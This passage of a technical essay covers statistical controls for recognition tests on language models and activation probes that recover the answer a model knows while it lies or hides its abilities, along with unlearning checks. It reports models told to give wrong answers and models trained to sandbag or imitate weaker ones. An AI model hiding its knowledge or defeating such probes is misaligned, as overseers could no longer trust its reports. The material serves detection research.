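so that unseen texts resembling the training texts count most. The researchers trained a small model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from Trump's second term as the unseen texts. Before weighting, the AUC was above 0.95. Afterwards it was close to 0.6, about the same as with unseen Biden titles. The correction fails when the groups hardly overlap. A text with a π of 0.99 has a weight of 99, and a handful of such texts can decide the result.

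All three replies can support a claim about a collection if the comparison texts are good enough. None of them gives the false positive rate for a single text, so Zhang and colleagues' argument still holds on that point.

### Six right out of ten

Recognition tests about real facts usually have the same problem, because nobody drew the true options at random. The tester has to estimate the naive choice rate and use that estimate in the calculation.

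Suppose that a test has ten questions with four options each, and the model picks the true option six times. If an ignorant respondent picks it with probability *n* on each question, independently, the probability of at least six hits is

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, i) × nⁱ × (1 − n)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 6 to 10

At the chance rate of 0.25, this probability is 0.020, which many researchers would report as significant. It rises to 0.26 at a naive choice rate of 0.45, which makes the result unremarkable.

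Even the 0.020 shows only that ignorance explains the result badly. Knowledge may not explain it any better. The likelihood ratio compares the two explanations. If a model that has the facts picks the true option with probability *a*, then for *h* hits in N questions

LR = (a/n)ʰ × ((1 − a)/(1 − n))ᴺ⁻ʰ

If *a* is 0.9 and the naive choice rate is 0.25, each hit multiplies the odds in favour of knowledge by 3.6 and each miss multiplies them by 0.13. Six hits and four misses together multiply the odds by 0.69, which counts slightly against knowledge, because a model that knows the facts would rarely miss four questions out of ten. If the naive rate is 0.45 instead, the same result counts against knowledge by about 14 to 1.

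Nine hits give a ratio of about 13,500 to 1 in favour of knowledge if the naive rate is 0.25, but only 93 to 1 if it is 0.45. As in the amnesia case, whether 93 is enough depends on the prior odds. If one model in a hundred has read the proceedings, a ratio of 93 raises the probability that this model has read them from 1% to 48%, while a ratio of 13,500 raises it to more than 99%.

The ratio also depends on *a*. A model that had read only half the proceedings might pick the true option 60% of the time. Six hits would favour partial knowledge over ignorance by 15 to 1 at a naive rate of 0.25, but by less than 2 to 1 at 0.45. A tester who chooses *a* after seeing the result can nearly always find a value that favours knowledge, so it is better to measure *a* beforehand on models known to have the facts.

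### When the questions differ

Questions in the same test can have very different naive choice rates. The likelihood ratio then has a separate factor for each question:

LR = Π (aᵢ/nᵢ) over the hits × Π ((1 − aᵢ)/(1 − nᵢ)) over the misses

Suppose that five of the ten congresses met in capitals, where naive respondents pick the true option 80% of the time, and five in small towns, where they pick it 10% of the time. The average is again 0.45. If *a* is 0.9 for all ten, a hit on a capital multiplies the odds by only 1.125, while a hit on a small town multiplies them by 9.

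| Six hits out of ten | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| All five capitals and one small town | 405 to 1 against knowledge |
| All five small towns and one capital | 4,150 to 1 in favour of knowledge |
| Any six, if every naive rate were 0.45 | 14 to 1 against knowledge |

Reporting only the total score discards most of this evidence. The total can still give a valid p-value if the tester uses the individual rates. In this example, the probability of at least six hits is 0.17 with the individual rates, compared with 0.26 when the average rate is used for all ten.

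Questions detect knowledge best when an ignorant respondent would seldom choose the true option. But when that rate is low, a small error in estimating it greatly changes how much each hit counts. If naive respondents pick the small town 20% of the time instead of 10%, each hit is worth 4.5 instead of 9, and five hits together are worth 1/32 as much.

### Subtracting a naive model's preference

Counting hits ignores how strongly a model prefers an option. If the tester can read the probabilities, a difference score uses them. For a model M, the lead of the true option *t* over the foils *f* is

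lead(M) = log P_M(t) − average of log P_M(f) over the foils

and the difference score is

D = lead(tested model) − lead(naive model)

Suppose the tested model gives the four towns in the Vienna question probabilities of 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, and the naive model gives them 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. With natural logarithms, their leads are 4.19 and 2.54, so D is 1.65.

This result could reflect recognition, or the tested model could simply be more decisive than the naive model. Multiplying every log-ratio between two of the naive model's options by 1.65 would change its 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% to the tested model's 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%, so D alone cannot separate the two explanations. A more decisive model would also have a high D on other questions that neither model could have learned and where the naive model favors one option by a similar margin. The tester can calculate D for such questions and subtract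 the average from the original D.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured how much this second subtraction can matter. The researchers repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. A coin flip decided which one. The developer's own run, without the insertions, was the control. If L is the average log-probability per token, the gain of a document *d* and the effect of training on it are

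τ(d) = L_tested(d) − L_control(d)

effect = average of [τ(inserted document) − τ(its partner)]

For scientific papers, the effect was 0.023. But papers that neither model had been trained on also gained 0.042, most likely because the tested model had been trained on so many other papers. A tester who compared only the two models would have put the effect at 0.065, almost three times the correct figure.

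The coin flips also make it possible to calculate a p-value. If training on a document had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers flipped the signs at random many times and counted how often the average was at least as high as the real one. With N pairs, the p-value can't go below 1/2ᴺ, so with five pairs the lowest possible value is 0.031, which occurs when all five differences are positive.

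Among documents the model had not previously seen, the inserted one had the higher gain in 85% of pairs, and 13 pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. Single documents were much harder to identify. With one threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the difference between the two models identified only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A tester who has only one question about one congress faces a similar difficulty, no matter how good the control is.

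### What a small pilot can miss

The calculations so far treat the naive choice rate as known, but in practice it comes from a pilot, which may be small. In one pilot, 20 outsiders answered two-option questions, and a question was kept if between 30% and 70% of them chose the true answer. A question with a true rate of 70% passes this screen if at most 14 of the 20 choose that answer, which happens about 58% of the time. A question with a true rate of 80% still passes about 20% of the time.

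The pilot figures for the surviving questions are also misleading, because the screen keeps questions whose pilot results happened to be low. Questions with a true rate of 70% that pass the screen average 63% in the pilot. A tester who assumes that every surviving question is an even guess makes a larger mistake. On ten questions with a true rate of 70%, an ignorant respondent would get at least nine right 15% of the time, but the tester would calculate 1%.

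Suppose a pilot collects 20 answers to four-option questions and nine of them are the true option, giving an estimated naive rate of 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.66. As the naive rate rises across that interval, the likelihood ratio for nine hits in ten falls from about 9,600 to about 5.

Treating the estimate as exact also overstates the evidence on average, because dividing by a number that is too low raises the result more than dividing by one that is too high lowers it. If the true rate is 0.45 and a pilot is equally likely to give 0.35 or 0.55, the calculated ratios are 756 and 19. Their average is 387, four times the correct 93. Liu and colleagues describe the same bias in estimates of how many suspect texts a model has read.

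The remedy is to average the probability of the result under ignorance over all the rates that the pilot leaves plausible before calculating the ratio. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, choosing the true option in nine of 20 pilot answers gives a ratio of 29 to 1 for the test's nine hits. A pilot with 90 in 200 would give 78 to 1, close to the 93 to 1 for a rate known exactly. Language models can answer thousands of pilot questions cheaply, so this uncertainty is easy to reduce.

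### Ten questions with the same weakness

More answers from one naive model won't show how much naive models differ. A model that tends to choose capitals benefits on every question where the true option is a capital. If the same person wrote all the foils, a model that picks up on one of the writer's habits may benefit on all ten questions. The binomial formula and the likelihood ratios above assume that an ignorant respondent's results are independent from question to question, but a tendency that affects several questions makes those results correlated.

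Suppose that naive models pick the true option 45% of the time on average, and that their individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The correlation between a randomly chosen naive model's results on two questions is then

ρ = 0.15² / (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.09

For estimating an average rate, N questions are worth about

N′ = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten questions are worth 5.5, a hundred are worth 10, and no number of questions is worth more than 11. Asking one question twenty times with the options shuffled is the extreme case, where ρ is close to 1 and twenty answers are worth little more than one.

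The effect on the likelihood ratio is large. The table gives the ratio for nine hits in ten when *a* is 0.9. The last column assumes that naive models' rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates between 0 and 1, with the same correlation.

| Average naive choice rate | Independent results | Correlation of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13,500 to 1 | 190 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 93 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

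At a naive rate of 0.25, even this modest correlation makes the ratio about 70 times smaller. In the OLMo experiment, the shared error was the general gain on scientific papers. When the researchers compared unseen posts from a question-and-answer site with 13 papers they had not inserted, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, and adding papers would only have made this result look more certain.

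Random draws protect canaries from this. If no canary has influenced the model, its preferences are fixed and each draw is separate, so the ranks are independent. Once the model has trained on some of the canaries, random draws no longer guarantee that independence. Even and colleagues point out that every item affects the one trained model that scores all the others, so a planted number can change the rank of one that was left out.

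For ordinary questions, the tester can avoid estimating the correlation by giving the whole test to several naive models and comparing total scores. If *b* of *m* naive models score at least as high as the tested model, the p-value is again (1 + b)/(m + 1). The totals already include the effect of any leaning that helps on many questions, provided that the naive models are as likely to have it as the tested model. But each model counts as one observation, however many questions it answers, so the tester needs at least 19 naive models for the p-value to reach 0.05. Two releases built on the same base model count as fewer than two independent observations.

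## A concealed information test on activations and what its controls exclude

In September 2026 Dingeto adapted the Concealed Information Test to the activations of a language model. The method, called the Probe of Internal Recognition, is designed to detect which option the model treats as correct, whatever answer it then gives. It uses questions that the tested model gets wrong for comparison, rather than a naive model, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well those questions substitute for one.

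### From options to a score

The tester first needs questions the model can reliably answer correctly. Dingeto puts each question to the model several times, rotating the options, and counts the answer as known only if the model is right in every order. This excludes questions the model gets right only because it tends to choose the letter B.

The model then reads a known question with its options, and the tester records the activations at the last token of each option. Let x(q, j) be the activations at one layer for option *j* of question *q*, and let *t* be the true option. The tester subtracts the foils' average from the true option's activations and averages the result over all N known questions:

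w = (1/N) Σ [ x(q, t) − (1/(k − 1)) Σ x(q, f) ], where the inner sum runs over the foils *f*

Whatever a question's options have in common, such as its subject, cancels out. The list of numbers *w* is a direction in which true options tend to differ from foils. The tester projects each option of a new question onto it,

s(q, j) = w · x(q, j)

and takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises. In some models a few activations are so large that they swamp the rest, so Dingeto first rescales each number to the same mean and spread. On Gemma 3 this raised the probe's accuracy from 0.389 to 0.735.

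The method needs little data. On Gemma 2 9B, it reached an accuracy of 0.82 with ten known questions and did hardly better with 160. Token position mattered more than the number of questions. The probe reached 0.85 on an option's last token but only 0.53 on its first, before the model had processed the whole option. The signal appeared only in the middle layers.

In the main experiment, Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they knew. The probe still identified the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%. On questions the models did not know, which served as the unknown-item baseline, it identified the right answer 28% to 40% of the time. The probe also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide their abilities, with accuracies of 93% and 90%. It did worse on a model trained to imitate a weaker one, identifying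 63% of the hidden answers.

When a model lies on a two-option question, the right answer is the option it did not give, so a probe could seem to succeed by identifying the false answer. A probe that exploited this scored 0.985, but it dropped to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies. The Probe of Internal Recognition passed the same check on questions with more than two options. It therefore finds roughly the answer the model would have given honestly, but a model can give an honest answer without having learned the fact.

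### A model that knows nothing but has known questions

Suppose a model has read nothing about any of a hundred old congresses. Each question asks where one of them met and offers a capital and three small towns. The model always picks the capital because congresses usually meet there. Forty of these congresses did meet in the capital, and the model gets them right whatever order the options are in. The test therefore counts those forty as known and the other sixty as unknown.

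Suppose that the activations at the end of each option include its plausibility, g(q, j), along some direction *u*, and that everything else in them averages out. Then

w = u × average of [ g(q, t) − average of g(q, f) over the foils ]

The true option is always the most plausible one on the forty known questions, so the average is positive and *w* points along *u*. The probe has learned to find the most plausible option, so on new questions about congresses it will be right on every known question and wrong on every unknown one. This produces the largest possible gap in accuracy between known and unknown questions, even though the model has no stored facts about any congress.

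A probe that only found the model's favourite answer would score far below 25% on questions where the model firmly prefers a foil. Dingeto's baselines were between 28% and 40%, so the pure version of this explanation does not fit. Such a probe could still produce these baselines if the model had no firm favourite on many of the unknown questions, or if the truth was often a close second. For example, if the probe were right on 45% of questions without a firm favourite and 20% of those with a wrong one, an equal mix of the two would give a baseline of 32.5%. In one of Dingeto's tests, where the direction came from a different set of questions, the baseline fell to 21%.

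Real models know some facts and guess the rest, which makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Suppose that naive respondents pick the true option 80% of the time on forty of the questions and 10% of the time on the other sixty. A model has learned half the facts in each group and guesses the others as a naive respondent would, but always the same way for a given question. It will then be right on

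40 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 36 of the forty

60 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 33 of the sixty

The model answered 19 of these 69 "known" questions correctly by luck. The naive choice rate is 47% on the known questions and 19% on the unknown ones, because requiring a right answer selects questions that are easy to guess. If the probe scores 80% on the known questions, a tester who subtracts 19% instead of 47% attributes 61 points to knowledge of the facts instead of 33.

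### Marking the favoured option

Nobody seems to have repeated Dingeto's experiments yet, but Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, ran a very similar test on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained a probe on the activations at the line break after each option in school science questions, then tested it without retraining on questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" From the middle layers onwards, the probe picked the right colour every time.

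The second task needs no stored fact, since the prompt contains the answer. The direction that Wong and colleagues found therefore marks the option the model will favour, whether the model remembered the answer, inferred it or just read it. Dingeto's direction probably does something similar. It was fitted to questions about dangerous subjects, but it also found 81.5% of the right answers on MMLU, a broad exam, and 90.0% on school science questions. This transfer is useful in practice, but it shows that the direction is not specific to one body of facts.

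A strong association can also look like a remembered fact inside a model. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago helps it say where he studied but misleads it into naming Chicago as his birthplace. The researchers blocked Llama 3 8B from attending to the subject's name and sorted its wrong answers by how much its prediction changed. In 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers, the change was larger than for an average correct answer, so the model had relied heavily on the name.

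Methods that detect errors from the model's internal signals had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other wrong answers, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on these. Cheang and colleagues studied answers the model wrote rather than options on a list. If the result also holds for listed options, a model that merely associates Austrian hosts with Vienna could look much like one trained on the bell founders' proceedings.

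Some probes do separate truth from what is likely in context. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B with examples containing wrong answers and a rule that rewarded them, which made the next false answer more likely than the true one. Three earlier probes still ranked the true answers higher, with an AUC of at least 0.98, while the other probes scored between 0.40 and 0.79. But the same three scored between 0.07 and 0.14 in another test, where the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it, apparently because they had learned to recognise compliance as much as truth.

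The researchers then trained a probe partly on questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, so that compliance and truth no longer went together. It scored 1.00 on both tests. They did not examine Dingeto's probe, but its training questions have the same kind of fault if plausibility and truth usually go together in them. A tester could correct this in the same way, by adding known questions on which naive respondents prefer a foil.

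### What the text alone gives away

Dingeto also tested whether the wording of the options reveals the answer, by having a text-only decoder guess the true option without access to the tested model's activations.

| Setting | Text-only decoding | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, model trained to hide answers | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Open questions, honest model | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Open questions, model trained to hide answers | 0.68 | 0.74 |

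The first result is good evidence that the probe was not relying on option length or repeated words. The other results are weaker evidence. On the open questions, the candidates came from the model's own samples, and the chance rate for the honest model was 0.42. The text alone accounted for 12 of the probe's 29 points above chance. When the model was hiding its answers, the probe scored only six points higher than the text alone. Dingeto explains that on factual questions the right answer also tends to be the candidate most relevant to the question.

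What such a control excludes depends on which cues its decoder can use. A decoder that compares words can detect that an option repeats part of the question. But unlike a large language model, it can't use the fact that international congresses tend to meet in capitals, so it can greatly underestimate the naive choice rate.

Villuri and colleagues measured this difference in their experiment with logical conclusions. A general-purpose text encoder separated true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.642, and a count of shared words reached 0.759. The probe on the model's activations reached 0.962 with the right premises, 0.828 with premises from a different problem, and 0.817 with no premises. About two-thirds of the probe's margin over chance remained when the model could not have checked the conclusion. The text encoder's result alone would have greatly understated how much information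 the conclusions contained about whether they were true.

The choice of foil greatly affected how well the probe scored without the premises. When Villuri and colleagues made the foil by negating the true conclusion, the probe scored 0.933 without the premises. When they kept the conclusion's words but swapped the roles, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. A tester could run the same check on Dingeto's probe by removing the question and reading the activations at the options. This would better estimate what that model can infer from the options, although the model might sometimes reconstruct the question.

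Text-only decoding also shows that the known and unknown questions can differ in their text. Dingeto built a probe to distinguish questions whose answers a model was hiding from questions whose answers it did not know. On the two models from other researchers, a text-only classifier reached AUCs of 0.660 and 0.621, and the probe did much better, at 0.892 and 0.848. The classifier's success means that the two sets of questions differed in more than whether the model knew the answers. On a model that Dingeto had trained, the text-only classifier was near chance at 0.517, and the probe scored 0.718.

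### The same questions after unlearning

Unlearning allows a fairer comparison because the tester can give the same model the same questions and options before and after. Dingeto used RMU, which pushes the activations on unwanted text away from where they were, and NPO, which trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability.

| Model | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
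| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biology | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biology | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Accuracy for both Gemma and Qwen fell almost to the unknown-item baseline of 0.35. The wording had not changed, so these results are stronger evidence than the gap between known and unknown questions. If the probe had relied on fixed clues in the text, and the model could still represent them, accuracy should not have fallen.

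But unlearning, like a strict filter, may remove general knowledge along with the facts. If a model forgot both the bell founders' proceedings and the tendency of congresses to meet in capitals, the probe's preference for Vienna would disappear, but it would be unclear which loss was responsible.

The unlearning may also have damaged the activations without removing the fact. In one run, Dingeto tried to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma. Accuracy in cybersecurity ended at 0.34, below the baseline of 0.42, but accuracy also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. These drops suggest either considerable side effects or knowledge shared between the subjects. Dingeto says that the Qwen and Zephyr models, which came from elsewhere, had forgotten more than they should.

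Some evidence points against general damage. In the Gemma experiment, the probe still scored about 0.75 on a positive control, so it had not stopped working altogether. It also scored 0.90 on a model altered by circuit breaking, another method that interferes with activations. A more specific check would give the unlearned model biology questions together with a passage containing the answers. If the probe could still find the right option, as Wong and colleagues' probe did with the colours, the model's representation of biology options would be intact and the missing fact would be the better explanation.

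The fact may also survive where a linear probe cannot find it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a small decoder on each layer of unlearned models to write out the forgotten answers, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. When asked what year a stag party took place, the unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder on its 28th layer gave the right year, 2005.

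On Zephyr, RMU had looked better than the other unlearning methods by multiple-choice scores, and earlier researchers had found little with linear probes. But the decoders recovered more knowledge after RMU than after the other methods. Dingeto's probe score fell from 0.91 to 0.46 with the same model and method, so that fall does not establish that the model had lost its biology knowledge.

The direction that encodes the information may also have changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends testing one fixed direction across all conditions and reporting its results beside those of probes refitted to each condition. If the old direction fails on the unlearned model but a new one works, the information is now encoded in a different direction. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer find the information, though a stronger decoder still might.

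### What a network without the fact looks like

Reisizadeh and colleagues' result also needs a control. A decoder trained on hundreds of answers about a subject may learn to guess other answers about it, even when the model never learned them. Researchers have measured how large this effect can be in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the data in question.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, 2026) trained networks on nine of the ten kinds of image in a dataset. The networks never gave the tenth kind as an answer, but a linear probe on their activations, trained with labelled examples, identified 77% of its images. The corresponding figure for the original network, trained on all ten kinds, was 94%. The features the networks learned from the other nine kinds were evidently enough for the probe to learn the tenth.

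Probes scored 77% on networks retrained without the images. A tester who expected a score near 10% from such networks would have mistaken most of that 77% for memory. Probes scored higher, at 92%, on networks that had unlearned the images through training on random labels. After two other unlearning methods they scored only 67% and 62%, so those methods had disrupted the features more than leaving the images out of training would.

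Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared unlearned image classifiers with ten retrained ones, because retrained networks also differ among themselves. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the retrained networks scored 0.80 with each other on the forgotten images. The seven unlearning methods scored between 0.02 and 0.63. The method that scored 0.02 reduced accuracy on the forgotten images to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on the images it was supposed to keep from 98% to 28%.

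These figures do not transfer to Dingeto's probe, because learning to name a kind of image from labelled examples is easier than finding the right answer to a question that was not in the probe's training data. The figures do show why neither chance nor a set of harder questions can serve as a control in place of a model that lacks the fact.

### Pushing a wrong option

Dingeto also tried to show that the model uses the direction. While Gemma 2 9B read a known question, Dingeto added a multiple of *w* to its activations at the tokens of a wrong option:

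x(q, j) → x(q, j) + αw

The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time. Random directions of the same size produced the choice 0.5% of the time, and the direction for the option's letter never did. Larger multiples had larger effects. Another model, Phi-4, chose the option 12.2% of the time.

The intervention shows that the direction *w* can influence the choice and that its effect differs from making a letter more likely. It does not show that *w* carries a stored fact, because adding *w* to Melk should also make the model choose Melk more often if *w* meant "this option seems the most plausible". In about four cases out of five, the model did not choose the option *w* was added to. Dingeto also tried removing the direction, but the results did not establish that the model needs it.

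Wong and colleagues' experiments suggest what such a direction may do. They took pairs of prompts in which two options had exchanged either their letters or their contents, and copied only the part of the activations along their probe's direction from one prompt to the other. They measured the effect on the score of the original answer letter:

share restored = (score after copying − score in the altered prompt) / (score in the original prompt − score in the altered prompt)

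Copying the signal to the option with the same letter restored 75% to 87% of the difference in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. Copying it to the option with the same content restored almost nothing and in one case made the difference larger. The signal seems to mark a position on the list, which later layers use to choose a letter. A model could mark a position for any reason. However, Wong and colleagues warn that changing a single direction may miss a representation spread over several.

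### The experiment that is missing

The control that would settle most of this is a second model, as capable as the first but trained without the facts. The twins that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without dangerous biology would be a reasonable pair. The tester would put the same questions to both, with the same foils, and compare the probe's accuracy R on each:

effect of the facts = R(informed model) − R(naive model)

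Suppose the probe scores 0.85 on the informed model and the unknown-item baseline is 0.35. If the naive model also scores 0.35 on those questions, the baseline was right and the facts account for 50 points. If it scores 0.60, they account for only 25.

The tester should fit each model's direction on subjects that both models learned. This would keep the probe from learning anything about the target subject, and Dingeto's transfer results suggest that it would reduce accuracy only slightly. The tester should also compare the probe's accuracy on the two models using other questions from those shared subjects. If the probe scores 0.85 on one model and 0.70 on the other, it works less well on the second model in general, and a low score on the missing facts would prove little.

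The tester should not use the informed model's own answers to decide which questions count as known. Even two ignorant models have somewhat different preferences. If one favours the true option on only 70% of the questions that the other happened to get right, selecting those questions would create a gap of up to 30 points between them, though neither has the facts. Instead, a third model that has the facts could choose the questions, or the tester could use every fact stated in the documents that the filter removed.

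There would be enough questions for the experiment. The unfiltered twin answered about 670 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, though it would answer fewer correctly in every order of the answer choices. With 300 questions, the 95% margin of error on a difference such as that between 0.85 and 0.50 would be about seven percentage points. Repeating the experiment with other pairs of twins would show how much the result depends on the particular models.

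An easier version of the test would teach a model invented facts with randomly drawn answers and use the model from before that training as the control. As with the secret-keeping models, success would not guarantee that the test works on facts from ordinary training, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

Dividing the known questions by how often naive models choose the true option would make even the existing results easier to interpret. If the probe still scored 0.80 on questions where naive models choose the truth only 10% of the time, the plausibility of the true option would be a poor explanation for the score. All these experiments, like the original, assume that nobody has trained the model to defeat the probe.
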